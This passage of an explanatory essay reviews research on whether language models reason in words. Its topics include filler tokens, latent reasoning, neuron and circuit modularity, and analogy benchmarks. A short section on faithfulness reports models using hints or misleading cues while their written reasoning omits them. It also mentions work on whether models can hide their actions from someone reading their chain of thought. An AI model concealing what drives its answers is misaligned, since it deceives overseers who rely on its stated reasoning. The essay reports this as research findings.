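| Positions swapped | Position of the ball |
|---|---|
| (start) | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 |

Each line depends only on the line before it and on one swap. The work per line stays small however long the game lasts.

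A model that has to answer immediately can't process the swaps one per layer if there are more swaps than layers, but it can combine them in parallel. The first round of computation merges neighbouring swaps into rearrangements of all five cups, the next merges those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Six swaps take three rounds and a thousand take ten. Because the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, a long enough list needs more layers than the model has. Mathematical shortcuts avoid this problem for three or four cups, but most complexity theorists believe that no shortcut exists for five or more.

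Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written steps add in general. A transformer that writes none can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using gates that can compare counts and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. The cup game is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states (here the five positions) as it reads its input. What a transformer can do beyond TC⁰ depends on how the number of written steps grows with *n*, the length of the input:

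| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About *n* | Any finite automaton, including the cup game |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the class P, the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

More precisely, if CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t* written steps, and *t* is at least *n*, then, leaving aside logarithmic factors,

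TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

The left half means that *t* written steps are enough to imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look up what it needs from earlier steps. The theorem assumes a slightly idealised transformer, but the general point does not depend on the idealisation. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps let finite-precision transformers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

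The tokens in this proof record the moves of a machine, and each step depends on that record, but the tokens need not be words of any language. The theorem therefore explains how text can help as a memory even if its meaning in English plays no part. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also does not explain why a particular model might lose track of the ball after twenty swaps, since twenty swaps require only five rounds and a network with dozens of layers has enough layers for them.

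### Dots in place of words

If a model writes a dot after each swap instead of where the ball is, the text no longer records the ball's location. The dots still give the network more positions at which to compute, and later positions can read the activations at earlier ones. But the token fed back into the lowest layer is always a dot, whatever the network has computed, so the top layer's results never return to the bottom. Dots therefore add parallel computation but no further serial steps, and a transformer with polynomially many of them is still confined to TC⁰.

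In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed a task suited to this kind of help. The model sees a list of short digit strings, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Checking every triple is a lot of work for one pass, but a network can divide the work among the dots. At each dot, one layer adds a different pair of strings, and the next looks for a third that completes the sum.

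"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 10 million examples. Half of them wrote out the sums of all the pairs in a list, and the other half had dots in place of the sums. On lists of twelve strings, the model solved every test problem using only dots. A model trained to answer immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, although it had trained for five times as long. On an easier task about pairs, the scores were 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with dots and 78.7% with neither.

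This shows that meaningless extra tokens can help, but the transformer needed unusual training to benefit from them. When it trained on dots alone, it did no better than without them. Pfau and colleagues also trained models on a mix of dots and examples in which each written step depended on earlier results, as the steps in human working usually do. Eight of the nine models gained nothing from the dots, and the ninth hardly needed them. Ordinary text contains far more of this serial working than it does lists of independent sums, which may be why commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did not benefit from filler.

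Some later models do benefit from filler text, without any special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately, and it got 45% right. It got 51% right with counting from 1 to 300 inserted between the problem and the answer. Dots, dummy Latin, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. When the model could write out its reasoning, it got 90.6% right, so filler gave only about an eighth of the benefit of writing. Many other models gained nothing, and on arithmetic problems, counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

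The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Greenblatt found no reliable gain from filler in DeepSeek-V3 on arithmetic expressions, but *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised the same model's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. On questions that required adding two facts, it rose by only three percentage points. Filler placed before the question did not help, and a scrambled sequence of numbers or letters helped less than an ordered one.

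Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the network computes at the dots. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as though that layer were the last. On problems with two facts, the first fact was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones, and their sum appeared in the upper layers just before the answer. When the model got a problem wrong, both facts were usually still readable, but the sum was missing.

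These values also affect the answer. For pairs of problems with the same number to add but different facts, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into the other. The first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, although the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. So the activations at the dots carried part of the calculation.

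With a chain of thought, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it down, but with dots, the values appeared in the order the network forms them in a single pass, spread over more positions. This fits the theory that dots give a model more room for computation it can already do, whereas written steps let it do a different computation.

The hidden values could be read as numbers or as the names of cities and chemical elements. This is weaker evidence that the model reasons in words than it may seem, because the logit lens translates everything into the model's vocabulary and would show the nearest word even for a representation that was not word-like. The experiment does show that the reasoning did not take place in the visible text, which was a row of dots.

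### Feeding back activations instead of words

Replacing the written steps with dots removes both the words and the feedback. An experimenter can remove only the words by feeding the network's own activations back into the lowest layer, where the next token would normally go. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built such a system, Coconut, from GPT-2. They first trained it on written solutions, then replaced the first written step with activations, then the first two, and so on until no written steps were left.

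They tested it on school maths problems (GSM8k) and on ProsQA, a logic task made up of statements like "every yumpus is a rempus", in which the model has to find a path from one category to another. They also ran versions without the feedback or without the gradual training:

| How GPT-2 reached its answer | School maths (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Fed back activations | 34.1 | 97.0 |
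| Used blank tokens, same gradual training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Answered at once, same gradual training | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Answered at once, trained only on answers | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Fed back activations, no gradual training | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On ProsQA, the versions with blank tokens, or with no extra tokens at all, did almost as well, so most of the improvement must come from the gradual training, which taught the network to find the path within its ordinary layers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues similarly about chess that the benefit of latent training lies in the weights and not in the activations that the model feeds back. Hao and colleagues instead explain the ProsQA result by saying that activations can keep several paths open, while a written step commits the model to one. In one example, the model's highest probability for any next category was 0.33 after the first round of feedback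 and 0.87 after the second, as though it had explored several branches and then settled on one.

In school maths, the feedback mattered more. Coconut scored ten points above the version with blank tokens, so returning a result to the lower layers helped even when the result was not a word. It still scored nine points below the model that wrote its steps. Coconut learned to reason without writing only through gradual training that started from written solutions. The feedback did not help a version that skipped this training.

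Latent methods fell behind written reasoning as researchers moved to larger models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report that one of the best earlier latent methods matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but was 9.2 points behind on a Llama model with three billion parameters. Their system, LOTUS, nearly closed the gap, scoring 70.0% against 71.5% for written reasoning, and its reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast.

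LOTUS places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer and runs them through the whole network repeatedly. Fan and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of repetitions while keeping the 150 positions. With four repetitions accuracy was 52.6%, and with six it was 70.0%, which suggests that the model needed serial steps and not just space. (With two it was 14.6%, worse than the 38.3% of a model that answers at once, so at that end the training had probably failed.)

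LOTUS also depends on text during training. The procedure rewards each blank position for predicting the corresponding token of a written solution, and without this reward accuracy fell to 63.3%. After training, Fan and colleagues could read the correct token from 71% of the positions, though the model never prints these tokens. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that the geometry of latent steps closely resembles that of written ones in models with up to eight billion parameters. One would expect this of systems that learned from written steps, and it means that a model can still use something like words after it stops writing them.

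Two other papers help explain the limits of latent reasoning. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, trained models to write out only the most informative fifth or so of the tokens in each step and to handle the rest in activations. Average accuracy was a relative 9.6% higher than with fully latent methods on GPT-2 and 5.1% higher on a small Llama model. Writing out the most informative tokens also worked better than writing out random ones. Occasional written tokens may help by fixing exact quantities, such as digits, that could drift in activations. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that longer latent reasoning does not always improve results, and that running it to the end can lose a better answer from an earlier stage.

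Latent reasoning may work better than written reasoning when a system can make several attempts. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) kept the reasoning of two small models continuous in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, which raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would be correct. As of late 2026, latent reasoning in small models can roughly match written reasoning on school maths, and it is faster. Leading reasoning models write thousands of tokens on much harder problems, and these experiments do not show that activations could replace that much text.

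### Broken sentences and mixed languages

Another test is to delete part of the chain of thought and see whether the model can still answer correctly. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 500 competition problems, using a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. With its complete chains of thought, averaging about 3,500 tokens, the model got 92.8% right. When the researchers deleted half the tokens at random and had the model answer from the rest, it still got 90.6% right. Deleting half the sentences or steps also did little harm.

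Random deletion on this scale leaves almost no sentence grammatical, so the model did not need well-formed sentences to extract the answer from its chain of thought. But it had already written the chain in full, and these chains are repetitive. If a chain states a one-token answer four times, at least one mention survives in 94% of cases. The experiment shows how little of a finished chain the model needs to read, but not whether it could have solved the problems while writing in fragments.

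Chains of thought can also switch between languages partway through, as DeepSeek-R1's did during its development. Arthur points out that mixed text can still help a model reach the answer, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the underlying computation is linguistic. This is evidence against the idea that the model needs the grammar of any one language, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it relies on the meanings of words, because a Chinese word in an English sentence still means something. The model might have a single internal representation for both languages, or it might keep separate ones and translate between them, as a bilingual person can.

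A better test of whether sentences matter is to keep the steps and change the notation. Fan and colleagues trained two copies of the same Llama model on school maths solutions, one with solutions written as bare arithmetic expressions and the other with solutions in full sentences. The copy that wrote expressions got 71.5% of the questions right. The one that wrote sentences got 68.4% and took nearly three times as long to write its solutions. So sentences brought no advantage, even though the model had already learned mainly from prose and the questions were in English.

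### When the answer depends on the text

A model may use its chain of thought and still leave out something that affected its answer. Brauer and colleagues review experiments on faithfulness, or how well the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues put a misleading cue into the examples in a prompt, and the models followed the cue while writing plausible arguments that never mentioned it. Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints, which the models often used without saying so. In some settings, fewer than 20% of the responses that used a hint mentioned it.

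The model could still be using these chains as working memory, even though they are poor explanations. Someone following the cups might write down every position correctly without mentioning that a friend had whispered the first one. The omission would mislead a reader about where the answer came from, but each later position would still depend on the one before it.

Other experiments show that the content of the text can matter. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, which found that the intermediate values in the written steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter model influenced its answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the effects of the text's content and length, using decision problems that tend to produce well-known biases in people. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Across four families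 of models, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five problems that tested it. With only five problems, the result could be due to chance (p = 0.057), but it suggests that a few specific words may reduce bias more than hundreds of additional ones.

Answers probably depend more on the written reasoning when the problem is harder. On most of the tasks that Vankov and colleagues used, removing the chain of thought barely affected accuracy, so the text there was largely a by-product. For problems with many dependent steps, a model needs some record of its results. Brauer and colleagues mention an argument by Emmons and colleagues that when a task requires a chain of thought, models have difficulty hiding what they are doing from someone who reads it. This is presumably because they need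 to write down the steps that would reveal it.

For arithmetic and formal problems, the evidence therefore favours the view that models use the written words to store results more than to reason in. Digits and expressions work at least as well as sentences, models can still read results from broken sentences, and in small models activations can do much of the same job as the writing. This supports de Varda's view that the computation need not run in natural language, but it does not show that the writing has no function.

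Rothschild's position is stronger for problems that have no compact notation. A model working out why a witness changed her story has to keep track of what she knew, whom she feared and what she had said before. Few tokens other than words can record these things, and the record is useful only if later passes respond to what the words mean. In such cases it is hard to tell whether the words only store intermediate results or are also the medium of the reasoning. Most of the experiments that replace or delete words have used sums and logic puzzles rather than problems of this kind.

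## Whether reasoning and language use separate parts of a model

If a model does not reason in the text it writes, it must reason in its activations, but the same neurons that handle grammar and word meaning could also do this reasoning. De Varda's analogy with the brain would be stronger if training on text gave a network separate parts for language and reasoning, but the design of an ordinary transformer does not require this separation.

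Han and colleagues, a group at MIT that includes de Varda and Fedorenko, looked for such a division in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains and matched each domain to a different brain network. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition.

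### Finding the neurons behind a sum

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers. One pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", where the answers are 101 and 102. The network does mostly the same processing for both, such as recognising digits and a plus sign. Comparing the two cancels out this shared processing, much as subtracting the response to nonwords does in a brain scan.

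To measure how much one neuron contributes to the answer 101, a researcher could run the model on the first problem, give that neuron the activation it has on the second, and see how far the output moves towards 102. But even the smallest of the six models has more than a million neurons to test. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

score = (activation on 86 + 15 − activation on 86 + 16) × gradient

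The gradient is how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and its gradient is 0.3. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron scores close to zero if it responds identically to both problems or has no influence on the answer.

The formula assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation, which is only roughly true. Han and colleagues therefore used it to select neurons and then tested the selection by ablating those neurons. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

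### Four groups of neurons

They measured overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means two tasks from the same domain shared about 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains about 6%. The 3.0% overlap is low but far above chance, since two random selections of this size would have an overlap of about 0.05%. A clustering program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without being given their domains, came close to recovering all four domains.

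In the ablations, Han and colleagues interfered with the top neurons for one task while the model did a different one. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
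| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant. The separation is clearest between language and the other domains, and it holds in both directions, since ablating the other domains' neurons lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points.

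Most of the neurons in all four groups are mixed together in the middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the early layers parse the problem and pass the result to the neurons used for reasoning.

All six models take in and produce only text. Outsiders can't inspect most of their training data, but OLMo-2's developers have published its data, which makes it the best-documented case of text-only training. OLMo-2 also had the clearest separation, with 5.9 times as much overlap within domains as across them, although it was accurate enough on only 35 of the 46 tasks for them to be included. Training on text alone therefore seems to be enough to produce the division, but next-token prediction on prose may not be, because the training text also contained code and equations, and all six models were later trained to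 follow instructions.

### Whether shared wording explains the groups

Tasks within a domain share subject matter. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. The neurons might be responding only to this subject matter, in which case the groups would provide little evidence about reasoning.

As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It got both problems of a pair right 77% of the time on the language tasks, but at most 9% in any reasoning domain. It did worse on reasoning than guessing, which would give 25%, because it tended to give the same answer to both problems. The analysis separated language from reasoning but found almost no division among the three kinds of reasoning, so the prompts alone do not produce the four groups.

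Han and colleagues call GPT-2's remaining modularity an order of magnitude weaker than that of any large model, but their effect sizes are 0.37 for GPT-2 and 0.68 for the least modular of the six large models, a difference of less than a factor of two. GPT-2 is also much worse than the large models at representing what sentences are about, so its result doesn't rule out that a better model would group the problems by subject.

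For the second, more direct control, Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts of every two tasks were, using four methods that ranged from counting shared words to comparing sentence meanings with a separate neural network. They then clustered the tasks by each measure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, clusters based on neuron overlap scored 0.78, those based on sentence meaning 0.39 and those based on shared words 0.12. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But this extra overlap was about a third as large with the sentence-meaning measure as with the cruder ones, so subject matter probably accounts for part of the grouping.

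These controls covered the prompts but not the answers. Han and colleagues took their scores at the last position before the answer, where neurons that make particular words more likely strongly influence the scores. Physical problems often end in words like "floats" or "sinks", and many language problems end in a choice between two forms of one word. These similarities between answers could add to the overlap within each domain. They can't explain all of it, because the answers to the formal tasks included numbers, "Yes" and the names of fruit, and arithmetic still shared many more neurons with code than with physical reasoning.

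### What the ablations leave intact

The main ablation is milder than a lesion. It replaces the selected neurons' activations on "86 + 15 =" with the ones they would have had on "86 + 16 =". This keeps the activations within their normal range, but it also makes the result for language neurons less surprising. The two sums have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar has nearly the same activation on both, and the swap hardly changes it. The experiment shows that language neurons do not carry the information that distinguishes 101 from 102, but not that the model could add without them.

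Setting the neurons to zero is closer than the swap to what a stroke does. Han and colleagues tried this in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points on the rest, so the damage was still mostly limited to language. But a model that loses 8.5 points has kept most of its grammar, whereas S.A. and G.S., the two men with damage to the language areas, had almost none left. The ablation is therefore a much weaker test of whether reasoning can work without language than those two cases are. Zeroing the formal neurons lowered scores on formal tasks by 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 for the swap, which suggests that other neurons can do much of what the formal neurons do.

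In one example of heavier damage, Han and colleagues asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made mistakes in grammar and word forms but got the physics right. When they set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero instead, its English was fine but its physics was wrong. Separate systems would produce this pattern, though this is a single example.

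How separate the domains look also depends on how many neurons one counts. The accuracy figures in this table come from Qwen2.5-32B alone:

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss, same domain (points) | Loss, other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
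| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Overlap across domains rises partly because larger selections of neurons overlap more by chance. But two random selections of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, a quarter of the observed figure. The models seem to have a small number of highly specialised neurons and many more that several domains share. The claim of modularity is true of the specialised neurons but much less true of the network as a whole.

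### Localisers from neuroscience

In an earlier paper, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, as neuroscientists do with people in a brain scanner. They selected the units whose activations differed most between the two and set the top 1% to zero. Mistral-7B then continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When a random 1% of units were set to zero instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The selected units also responded more to sentences than to equations or code.

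The approach worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the contrasts used to locate the brain's multiple demand network and its network for thinking about other minds. They found specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models and specialised social units in four.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They selected mathematical units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones, and social units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating these units reduced performance no more than ablating random ones. On a mathematics test, performance fell most when they ablated the least active units. Ablating the mathematical units also reduced performance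 on the social tests more than ablating the social units did.

Jamaa and colleagues' result appears to contradict Han and colleagues, but it counts more against the localiser than against the idea that reasoning has its own neurons. The localiser assumes that a unit with a higher activation contributes more to the answer. That is reasonable for brain tissue, which needs more oxygen when it is active, but a unit in a network can have a large effect on the answer while its activation is small. Attribution patching avoids this problem because it multiplies the change in activation by its influence on the output. Jamaa and colleagues also used only addition and subtraction to find the mathematical units.

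The same doubt applies to the language units. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that a few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. A method that selects units by large differences is likely to pick these neurons, and even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance on almost any task. The output "Foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of grammar.

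### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead of single neurons. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 85% of a model's performance on a task when all other connections carry activations from a different problem. A circuit must be sufficient for the task, whereas an ablation shows only that the removed parts contributed. They found circuits for five language tasks and five functional ones in five models of two to eight billion weights, none of which had instruction training.

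The median overlap between circuits for two different language tasks was 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 between circuits for a language task and a functional one. If models had a single language network, the language circuits should share many connections. Every circuit included a backbone of connections running through all the layers.

A different comparison gave stronger evidence of separation. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it reproduced. Language circuits typically recovered 11% on other language tasks, compared with 1% in one direction and 5% in the other between language and functional tasks. These percentages are small, but clustering the tasks by them put all five language tasks in one group with no functional tasks. Circuits that share few connections can still do similar things if the shared connections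 are the important ones.

Part of the disagreement with Han and colleagues comes from the choice of tasks. Five of their eight language tasks test agreement, for example between "these" and "dishes", and Kryvosheieva and colleagues report in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) that such tasks share units. Hanna and colleagues' five language tasks have less in common, and include naming the category that roses belong to and forming the plural of an invented noun. Most of their functional tasks require a model to recall a fact or keep track of objects, and only one, choosing a later year, tests formal reasoning. Their study is therefore a better test of whether language forms a single system than of whether reasoning is separate from it.

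Arithmetic gives a cleaner comparison because the same sum can be written in digits or in words. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether it had read ordinary text or a sum. The classifier was right every time, at every layer after the initial conversion of tokens into numbers, even for sums in words. But it also perfectly distinguished sums in digits from sums in words, so perfect separation does not show that a model uses separate parts for the two. It classified school word problems as language at every layer, although solving them takes arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues did not change the activations, so they could not tell whether the model used the differences that the classifier detected.

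In October 2026, the same researchers published a causal test, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026). They extracted circuits from five models with up to eight billion weights, and varied the input and the task independently. A model might have to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, calculate "two times one plus three", or spell out the expression in words. The two calculation circuits overlapped fairly strongly, but the circuits for calculating and for spelling out the same expression did not. The overlap therefore depended more on the task than on the form of the input.

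Kisako and colleagues also tested a case where language and arithmetic should overlap. Finding the part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first resembles finding which words belong together in "many students study", since both require grouping neighbouring symbols. Yet neither circuit could do the other's task. The circuit for finding the first operation was also poor at calculating, which suggests that these models don't do arithmetic by working out an expression's structure and then following it step by step. They may instead combine several shortcuts.

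Arithmetic and language stayed generally separate under all three ways of setting a circuit's size, but some details varied. In Llama-3.1-8B, when Kisako and colleagues fixed the size at 2.5% of all connections, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do sums reasonably well, probably because it included connections that spelling did not need. They also warn that a few shared connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks, so low overlap does not prove that two circuits are independent.

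Results from attribution patching and circuits both suggest that language and formal reasoning are partly separate in models from several developers. The results agree less on how unified language and formal reasoning each are. Han and colleagues' scores cover only the neurons in the second block of each layer, so they leave out attention heads, some of which seem to handle abstract symbols.

### Format and origin

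A model could have separate neurons for reasoning that still represent a problem in something like words. The experiments with sums provide a little more evidence about format. Largely the same neurons or connections calculate a sum whether it is in digits or words, so the calculation is evidently not tied to one way of writing it. But a model could do this by first converting every sum into a single notation, and none of these experiments can show whether it does.

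The resemblance to the brain is also incomplete. Han and colleagues assigned their tasks to brain networks mostly by what each network is known for, and acknowledge that nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks. They assigned both syllogisms and arithmetic to the multiple demand network, but Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms did not increase that network's activity in people. If logic and arithmetic do share neurons in a model, the model differs from the brain in that respect.

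Han and colleagues suggest that the division appears because it prevents interference between abilities. Predicting a word can take several abilities at once, and mixing their codes in the same neurons would garble them. If abilities shared neurons, each adjustment to improve one would also disturb the others. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Biologists have proposed that brains specialise to save energy by using fewer neurons for each task, but training does not penalise a network for using many neurons, so saving energy cannot be the reason there.

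Lupyan and colleagues can accept all of this. They object to the evidence from adult brains because abilities may separate only as a learner becomes expert, and the same objection applies to a finished model. A network might first learn about causes by predicting sentences with "because" in them, and only later move that knowledge to separate neurons. In their 2025 paper, Kisako and colleagues also leave open whether a model needs good language skills before it can acquire good reasoning skills, and suggest limiting the language it learns from to find out. Researchers could also examine the copies of OLMo-2 that its developers saved during training and released, which would show whether its reasoning neurons were separate from the beginning or split off from the language neurons later.

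## How models represent abstract rules, and what data teaches them to

The experiments on neurons and circuits show roughly where a model reasons, but not whether the representations there depend on particular words. If they do, the model should do badly when it has to apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar symbols. If it instead represents the rule with variables, as algebra does with *x* and *y*, it should do almost as well with unfamiliar symbols as with familiar ones.

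### Letter strings and shuffled alphabets

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such letter-string analogies as a simple way to study how people see that two situations are alike. They have no single correct answer (someone could insist on i j k e), but people largely agree. Recent experiments use six kinds of change:

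| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Move the last letter forward | a b c d → a b c e |
| Move the first letter back | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d |
| Fix a wrong letter | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

Harder problems also alter the string that the solver has to change, for example by doubling its letters or reversing their order.

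In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types. It also did well on digit matrices, number puzzles the researchers had invented so that they could not have been in its training data. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. In a replication with the same title, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the effects on digit matrices with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B.

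The ordinary alphabet is a poor test of abstraction, however, because it appears so often on the internet. A model that had only learned that m often follows l could give the correct answer i j k m. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore used a made-up alphabet and also had letters move by two places instead of one. The alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. Moving the last letter of k w b f forward by one gives k w b z, and moving it by two gives k w b t. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these problems.

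In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested about 260 people and three GPT models on analogy problems using altered alphabets. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse as more letters were reordered, and worst with symbols. On the hardest problems, people did only slightly better than GPT-4, with 26% right compared with 20%.

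Webb and his colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, since the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people. It got 20 of 60 problems wrong with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two. Nearly half of its errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example, much as people's errors do.

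This reply is only partly convincing. GPT-4 was told to give just the answer when it worked without code, but with code it could also write out its reasoning, so the improvement might have come from the chain of thought. The counting explanation does have some support, because GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems that required it to extend a sequence by a step of two, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the step. However, Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet, which is all the counting that a step of one requires.

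Counting also cannot explain GPT-4's results on the digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with one cell missing, originally always the last. GPT-4 solved 81% of these, compared with 72% for people. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap in a random cell, people solved 77% and GPT-4 only 48%, although a separate check showed that it could always locate the gap. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for people or GPT-4. GPT-4's ability to complete the patterns evidently depended on the answer coming at the end, where predicting the next token is enough to fill it in, rather than on the use of digits.

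Newer models have mostly overcome the difficulty with alphabets. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 problems each from the benchmark that Webb and colleagues had used:

| Model | Steps of one (% right) | Steps of two (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
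| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in the earlier experiment got 51.5% right with steps of two, and four of the five models did better. Even at low effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the problems with steps of one. The problems had been public for more than two years, so they may have been in some models' training data. The weaker models did worst at fixing a wrong letter, where Qwen got 3% right with steps of two. This score may understate its ability, because scoring accepted only the intended answer. In the earlier experiment, all ten of GPT-4's wrong answers to problems of this type followed another valid rule.

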